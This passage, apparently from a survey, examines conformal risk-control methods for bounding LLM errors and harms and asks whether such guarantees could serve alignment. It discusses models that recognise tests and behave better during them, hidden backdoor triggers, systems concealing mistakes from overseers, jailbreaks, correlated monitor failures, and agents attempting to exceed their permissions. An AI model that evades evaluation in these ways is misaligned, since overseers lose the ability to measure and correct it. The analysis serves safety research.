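Real systems usually have to withhold more than the minimum because they can't tell exactly which answers are wrong. For example, if 25% of LLaMA-2's answers in Gui and colleagues' trivia experiment were wrong, a 5% error target would require withholding at least 21% of all answers. Releasing half of the correct answers, along with a few wrong ones, means withholding about 60%. Most of these answers are withheld because the predictor of correctness is imperfect, so a better predictor would allow many of them to be released.

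The signals in Kotte's experiments were often weak. One way to measure a signal is the chance that it ranks a good answer above a bad one, which is 50% for a coin toss. The margin between the model's most likely tokens scored 52% to 54% when the task was to find names. Agreement between repeated answers was the best general signal, at up to 82% on factual questions. Combining several signals usually improved the ranking slightly but never made it possible to certify a case that could not be certified with one signal alone.

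Even when the target is achievable, the calibration data must provide enough evidence that it is met. Kotte compares three ways to certify, with 90% confidence, that the average loss among released answers is no higher than α. The simplest, Hoeffding's bound, adds a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss on the n calibration answers that would be released, where δ is 0.1. Another, the empirical Bernstein bound, uses a margin that is smaller when the losses vary less.

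The third method treats calibration as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the true average loss is α or more. It starts with one unit of money and, for each calibration answer, multiplies the total by 1 + κ(α − loss), where κ is the size of the bet and can't exceed 0.5. With α = 0.1 and the largest bet, a correct answer multiplies the total by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%, so reaching ten is enough to reject it.

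The methods need very different amounts of data. If the released calibration answers contain no errors, certifying a 10% error-rate target takes 150 answers with Hoeffding's bound, 71 with Bernstein's and about 49 with the betting method. The order can change at higher error rates. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, Hoeffding's upper limit on the error rate is about 32%, which is tighter than Bernstein's limit of about 37%.

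Kotte tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets, using up to six reliability signals and four targets between 5% and 20%. This gave 716 combinations, though many share the same model or data. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, Bernstein's bound 72 and the betting method 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data in the main run. Over five random splits, one of the betting method's 409 certificates was violated.

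So the certificates were reliable but rare. The betting method produced 80, of which 72 were for the 88 combinations where the losses varied least. Filling in data records was the only task with such a small variance on average, and the models' average loss on it was just 0.03. When the target was relaxed to 40%, the best method certified 28% of the combinations for finding names, 13% for factual questions and 19% for multiple choice. A 40% error rate might be acceptable for a first rough sorting of documents, but hardly for answers that nobody will check.

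Larger models helped because they made fewer mistakes. Average loss fell from 49% to 43% to 36% as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 7 to 14 billion parameters. Much better models could meet strict targets on more of the tasks, but the experiments don't include any. Based on the formula, a user can do a quick first check of any new model by measuring its average loss on a few hundred labelled cases and comparing it with the target.

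Loss is harder to control when the data change after calibration. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, in 16 combinations where the average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84% and the target was 10%. A fixed threshold failed to keep loss within the target in 14 of them, as did a version of Gibbs and Candès's adaptive update at every step size tried. When the changes were milder, the update reduced violations from 15 of 25 cases to one.

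The results for the adaptive update need checking, because the preprint describes the update as lowering the threshold for release after high losses, which would release more answers when the system is doing badly. The sign may be reversed in either the description or the experiment. The minimum share of answers withheld doesn't depend on the update, and it was at least a third in these 16 combinations.

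Kotte also proves that if the system receives the loss only for answers it releases, and conditions may change in any way, no useful procedure can guarantee the target at all times. While the system withholds its answers, it gets no evidence of how good they are, so there is no basis for deciding when it can safely start releasing them again. A monitor that received the loss for every answer, including those withheld, stayed within the target in all 16 difficult combinations. On tasks where the target was achievable, it released between 65% and 97% of the answers. But a person or a reliable program must then grade every answer, which is much of the work the guarantee was meant to save.

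## Whether alignment theory could copy the pattern

Most uses of conformal prediction follow the same pattern. The user leaves a finished model unchanged, accepts one stated assumption, exchangeability, and chooses one setting, the target error rate. Calibration needs only a few hundred labelled cases and a sort. The user gets a bound on the error rate, which anyone can measure later by labelling new cases and counting the misses.

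Developers usually align a language model by training it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) point out that such training fixes one balance between helpfulness and caution, requires expensive data and computing, and is often impossible for customers who can use a model only through its developer's interface. It also gives no bound on how often the trained model will misbehave. A wrapper with a guarantee would avoid these problems, and since 2024 several teams have built such wrappers, each for some aspect of a model's behaviour.

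### Bounds on behaviour

*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) starts with properties that a user can state mathematically. For example, a model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive shouldn't predict longer survival for a later stage when everything else is the same. If a finished model breaks this rule, the user may not have the access or resources to retrain it.

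The method replaces each prediction with an interval and widens the intervals until violations become rare. To check for a violation, it takes one case, changes only the cancer stage, and compares the two intervals. If the interval for the later stage lies entirely above the interval for the earlier one, no pair of values from the two intervals can satisfy the rule, and the loss is 1; otherwise it is 0. Conformal risk control then finds the smallest widening for which the expected loss on a new case is at most α. The check never uses the true outcomes, so calibration requires no labels.

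The researchers tested the method on 9,568 records from a power plant, where efficiency should fall as a measurement called exhaust vacuum rises. The original model failed 75% of the checks. With α set at 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, the adjusted versions failed 10%, 5% and 1%. To get single predictions again, they moved each prediction up or down within its interval, depending on the exhaust vacuum. The mean squared error rose from 10.2 to 10.5 at the 10% target, and to 14.5 at the 1% target. A model trained from the start to satisfy the rule never failed a check, but its error was 16.2.

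The theorem behind the method is less direct than the one for coverage. It limits the chance that the intervals are "far" from the rule, meaning that every function obeying the rule falls outside them in more than a chosen share of cases. If a single check detects such intervals with probability ρ, the chance of getting them is at most α/ρ. With α = 0.05, this limit is 20% when ρ = 0.25, but 100% when ρ = 0.05, which guarantees nothing. The user can then put the cases in groups of 20 and count a group as a failure if any of its cases fails. From ρ = 0.05, this raises ρ to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and lowers the limit to about 8%, but 1,000 calibration cases then provide only 50 calibration points.

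Overman and Bayati applied conformal risk control to choosing among existing answers. A model called the Primary scores each answer for helpfulness, and a Guardian, which can be a more cautious model or a person, scores each for safety. If the Primary's top-scoring answer beats every other by more than a margin λ, the system returns it. Otherwise the Guardian chooses among the answers within λ of the top score. Calibration finds the smallest λ at which the expected loss in safety, compared with letting the Guardian choose from all the answers, is at most α.

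Their safety test used a public dataset in which annotators had compared two answers to each prompt and rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 3. They kept 3,552 prompts for which the more helpful answer was not the safer one. The Primary was GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore safety, and the Guardian chose the answer with the lower harm rating. The table gives averages over 30 random splits, each with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. "Excess harm" is the chosen answer's harm rating minus the safer answer's.

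| Limit on excess harm (α) | Average excess harm | More helpful answer chosen | Guardian consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Primary alone) | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% |

Average excess harm stayed below every limit. At the same level of harm, the method chose the more helpful answer up to 3.7 percentage points more often than a system that consulted the Guardian at random.

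The test was favourable in some ways. The Guardian used the annotators' own ratings, so it could never be wrong about harm. In real use, a person or another model would have to rate the answers to 72% of similar prompts to keep within the limit of 0.3. GPT-4.1 also chose the more helpful of two answers only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so there was little helpfulness to lose. The Guardian should never have chosen the more helpful answer, given how the researchers selected the prompts, but it did so 15.6% of the time. This suggests that the dataset's harm ratings sometimes conflict with the dataset's labels for which answer is safer.

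The same method can lower cost by giving up some accuracy. On 684 questions about common misconceptions, a small model alone got 56% right and a large one 83%. When the user allowed a loss of ten percentage points, the two models combined got 77% right for about two-thirds of the large model's cost.

A limit on average harm can still allow rare but serious failures. If 990 of 1,000 replies have a toxicity rating of 0.02 and the other ten have a rating of 0.9, the average is below 0.03. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the average over the worst replies, which is 0.9 for the worst 1% in this example.

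Their system draws several replies to each prompt and keeps those that an automatic toxicity detector scores below a threshold. If none passes, it declines to answer. For calibration, people rate the replies, and each prompt gets the rating of the worst reply kept. The guarantee is about these human ratings, so it holds even if the detector is poor, although a poor detector will need a stricter threshold and cause more refusals. Chen and colleagues promise a guarantee for finite samples in their introduction, but their main theorem holds only in the limit of many calibration prompts. They also describe more conservative bounds that do hold for finite samples. In either case, few calibration prompts contain information about the extremes, since the worst 1% of 500 prompts is only five.

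Developers also use language models to judge other models' outputs when there are too many for people to compare. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a cheap judge first compares two outputs. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. To measure confidence, the researchers prompt the judge five times, each time with sample preferences from a different human annotator, and average the results.

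The researchers tested this on pairs of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. When GPT-4 Turbo had to judge every pair, it missed this target in all 1,000 random splits. The full system judged 56% of the pairs and reached the target in 90.8% of the splits, in line with the 90% confidence level the researchers chose. Two cheaper models gave more than half of its verdicts. Without the allowance for chance, when the researchers used only GPT-4 Turbo and chose the most permissive threshold that kept disagreement on the calibration pairs below 10%, it met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

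Other methods have the same design, including Conformal Alignment, which selects outputs that are fit for use. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that releases, withholds or escalates replies according to one threshold. The gate needs correct answers only for calibration. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes extending this kind of control to AI agents that carry out long tasks.

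All these methods control outcomes that occur often enough to count and that a person or program can score. They also assume that the model behaves the same way during calibration as in use. All three conditions may fail for the harms that most worry alignment researchers.

### Rare harms need many labels

Suppose a developer wants at most one reply in 10,000 to do serious harm. If the loss is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the condition for conformal risk control is

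(harmful replies in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1/10,000.

Even if no calibration reply is harmful, the developer needs 9,999 of them. With one harmful reply, the number rises to 19,999.

This bound is also an average over calibration sets. A system that does harm twice in 10,000 replies, double the limit, has about a 14% chance of getting through 9,999 cases without a failure. If the developer wants 95% confidence that this particular system is within the limit, the number of cases without a failure must satisfy

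(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 29,956. The binomial bound that Jung and colleagues use reduces to this formula when there are no failures. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 cases.

A system that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail such a test. To have a 90% chance of no failures in 29,956 cases, a system needs a true rate of harm of about one in 284,000 or lower. The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that if a car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure, so 95% confidence that the rate is lower requires about three million failure-free miles.

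Whether 30,000 cases are too many depends on how long each one takes to label. If a person can rate a chat reply in a minute, the work takes about 500 hours, which is feasible for a large company. If an agent works on a task for a week and an expert needs a day to review it, the same number of reviews takes about 120 working years. The developer could review individual steps instead, but even if the risk at each step is low, the risk over the whole task can be high. If every step has an independent 1% chance of doing harm, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once.

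The developer might try to save labels by labeling mostly the replies that a monitor flags as suspicious. This finds failures faster, but the monitor may leave 99% of replies unflagged, and showing that harm among those is within a limit of one in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 labels. If harm is already more frequent than the limit, a system that can only release or withhold replies must withhold at least the share given by Kotte's formula.

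Combining safeguards looks more promising. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n². To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of harmful actions, a developer needs to test it on only 299 harmful examples, provided it catches them all. Two such monitors with independent failures would together miss at most one harmful action in 10,000. But monitors built from similar language models may well miss the same actions, and in the worst case the second adds nothing. Testing the pair directly for the 1-in-10,000 rate again takes about 30,000 examples.

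### Outputs that people can't judge

Any error in the calibration labels carries over to the guarantee. Suppose reviewers find security holes in 1% of the programs a model writes, but overlook 60% of the programs that have one. The real rate is then 2.5%. If they can't recognise a certain type of hole at all, their labels put no limit on how often it occurs.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee is explicitly about agreement with people. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a judge can reach the target level of agreement by making the same mistake.

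One reply is that the developer needs labels only for calibration, so they can be better than any that could be supplied during use. Pang and colleagues make this point about their gate, noting that the flag marking bad outcomes may be expensive to obtain because it is needed only for calibration. A panel of experts could spend several days on each of 300 programs, or the developer could wait six months to see which ones attackers had broken into. This doesn't help with outputs that no panel can evaluate, or whose effects take decades to appear.

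Another reply is to calibrate on properties that a program can check. The power-plant test needed no labels, and Overman and colleagues describe a similar check for predictions that should stay constant when one feature changes, a property related to fairness. A developer could similarly check whether an assistant's medical advice changes when only the patient's name does. But a model could pass this check by giving everyone the same harmful advice.

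Researchers in scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that people can't fully evaluate, are trying to make such judgments possible. In one approach, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and in another, people divide a hard judgment into easier ones. Conformal methods can't supply the labels, but if either approach produced reliable ones, conformal methods could use them for calibration.

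### Models that can recognise a test

Calibration cases may not be exchangeable with later cases even if a developer draws the prompts at random from real traffic. If the model can detect that it is being tested, and behaves better when it does, its scores in calibration will differ from its scores in use. Dalrymple and colleagues make this point about all empirical testing, which they argue can hardly rule out "deceptive alignment", where a system subverts an evaluation by detecting features that occur only in the test environment.

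Suppose a system does harm in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. It will do harm in one test in 20,000. A developer who runs 9,999 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no failures and certifying a limit of one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Even the stricter procedure, with 29,956 tests, would pass this system 22% of the time. If the developer knew that the system recognised 95% of tests, and that the tests it failed to recognise were typical, they could multiply the limit by 20 to correct it, but they cannot learn that percentage from the calibration data.

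The developer can remove the difference between tests and use by letting the model do real work, then labelling a random sample of the completed tasks. The model then has no separate test to recognise. The labelled tasks are exchangeable with later ones as long as conditions stay the same and the model can't predict which tasks people will review. But the developer has to deploy the model before knowing how safe it is, so this approach is suitable only if the possible harm is limited or people can check each action before it takes effect.

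It also can't detect a failure whose cause hasn't occurred yet. Someone might have planted a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that such a trigger can be cryptographically hard to find. Ordinary users can cause a similar problem by searching for weaknesses. According to the same paper, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, and users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of release. Prompts written to defeat a safeguard are not exchangeable with earlier prompts, whether or not the model can recognise a test.

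### Correcting a system after it fails

Conformal decision theory doesn't need exchangeability, but it requires the user to observe every loss and to have a safe setting to fall back on. If an AI system conceals its mistakes, the user can't observe every loss. If people notice only half of the failures and the target is 1%, the method can hold the rate of noticed failures at 1% while the real rate is 2%.

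The guarantee also assumes that every loss is survivable. A target of one catastrophe per 10,000 actions would allow a system that takes 1,000 actions a day to cause one every ten days. Making the system more cautious after an irreversible event does not help the people already harmed.

A developer can partly avoid this by applying the method to near misses. Suppose an agent's permissions prevent it from deleting a company's database. Each blocked attempt can count as a loss and make the agent more cautious, while the data stays intact. This adds the assumption that the permission system blocks every attempt, which engineers know how to test. A safe setting is also available if the agent can stop acting, though stopping may itself be dangerous for an agent that controls an electricity grid.

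### Guarantees from a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that high confidence in the safety of very capable systems will require more than tests. They propose guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. This evidence may be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computation.

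They compare this with the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

For a robot arm in a fenced area, engineers could write down the relevant physics and specify that the arm must never move while the gate is open. A proof would then cover positions the arm has never been in, whereas a conformal guarantee covers only cases like those in the calibration set. Because the proof would cover every input, the system couldn't evade it by recognising a test. The proof would also cover the rarest failures without thousands of labels.

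In exchange, the user must trust a description of the world, which is a much larger assumption than exchangeability. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect of the system that is relevant to safety. For an assistant that advises millions of people, this includes how people react to its advice. The specification would need to define harm, and they acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise. They also say that AI is hard to make safe partly because formal goals tend to leave a gap between what developers specify and what they intend. A safety specification is also formal, so it can leave the same gap.

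They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, and a world model that, where feasible, overestimates the possible effects. Overestimating has a drawback similar to that of a very wide prediction interval. If the world model treats enough harm as possible, the verifier will reject every useful action.

The world model is also hard to check. Anyone can test a claim of 90% coverage by labelling a few hundred new cases. But a world model is most valuable for situations that haven't occurred, so there are no outcomes to compare with its predictions.

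The two approaches might work together if conformal prediction put intervals around a world model's predictions and the verifier had to find a plan that is safe for every value in the intervals. But even with 99% coverage at each step, every run of a 100-step plan could contain a miss, because each step could miss in a different 1% of runs. The intervals would have to cover whole runs, as one version of the radiotherapy intervals covered every voxel of a patient, which would make them wider. The guarantee would again depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

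### Copying the theorem or copying its convenience

An alignment method could have the convenient features of conformal prediction without using its theorem. Jung and colleagues' method comes close. It leaves the judges unchanged, needs 500 labelled pairs, and bounds a rate of disagreement that users can measure themselves. But its proof uses the binomial distribution and a sequence of hypothesis tests instead of the argument from ranks. The user also has to choose both a target and a confidence level, while conformal prediction has only one setting.

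Better-known alignment methods lack several of the features. RLHF changes the model, leaves the user no setting to adjust afterwards, and provides no bound on harm. Overman and Bayati nevertheless list it first among the current ways of balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, so a method can become standard without a guarantee. "Rewarded soups", which blends copies of a model trained for different goals, gives the user a setting but requires access to the model's weights and doesn't bound the harm at any setting.

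Theorems about debate between models show that, under certain assumptions about computational complexity, a weak judge can supervise much stronger debaters. However, a user can't check whether those assumptions hold for two particular language models by labelling a few hundred cases.

Overman and colleagues' paper also contains a theoretical result about a simplified neural network whose training labels have a systematic bias. They show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently large network of this kind fails to satisfy the desired property, and that more data doesn't correct it. This is an argument against expecting alignment problems to disappear as models grow, but unlike their wrapper, it doesn't give a developer a procedure to run or a number to check for a particular model.

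Even a convenient method may have to wait for users, as conformal prediction did for nearly two decades.

Alignment researchers would find the measurable quantity hardest to copy. It is easy to count the share of replies that contain a toxic sentence, but hard to measure whether a system has the goals its developers intended. The conformal papers address narrower questions instead. In their titles and abstracts, "alignment" can mean predictions that fall as exhaust vacuum rises, or low toxicity ratings from human annotators.

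A more useful choice might be the share of tasks in which an agent tries to exceed its permissions. The permission system records these attempts automatically, so labeling them takes almost no work, and it blocks them, so the developer can tolerate failures while collecting data. If such attempts are common enough to count, the existing theorem could bound their rate on tasks like those already recorded. The bound wouldn't cover harm that the agent can do within its permissions.
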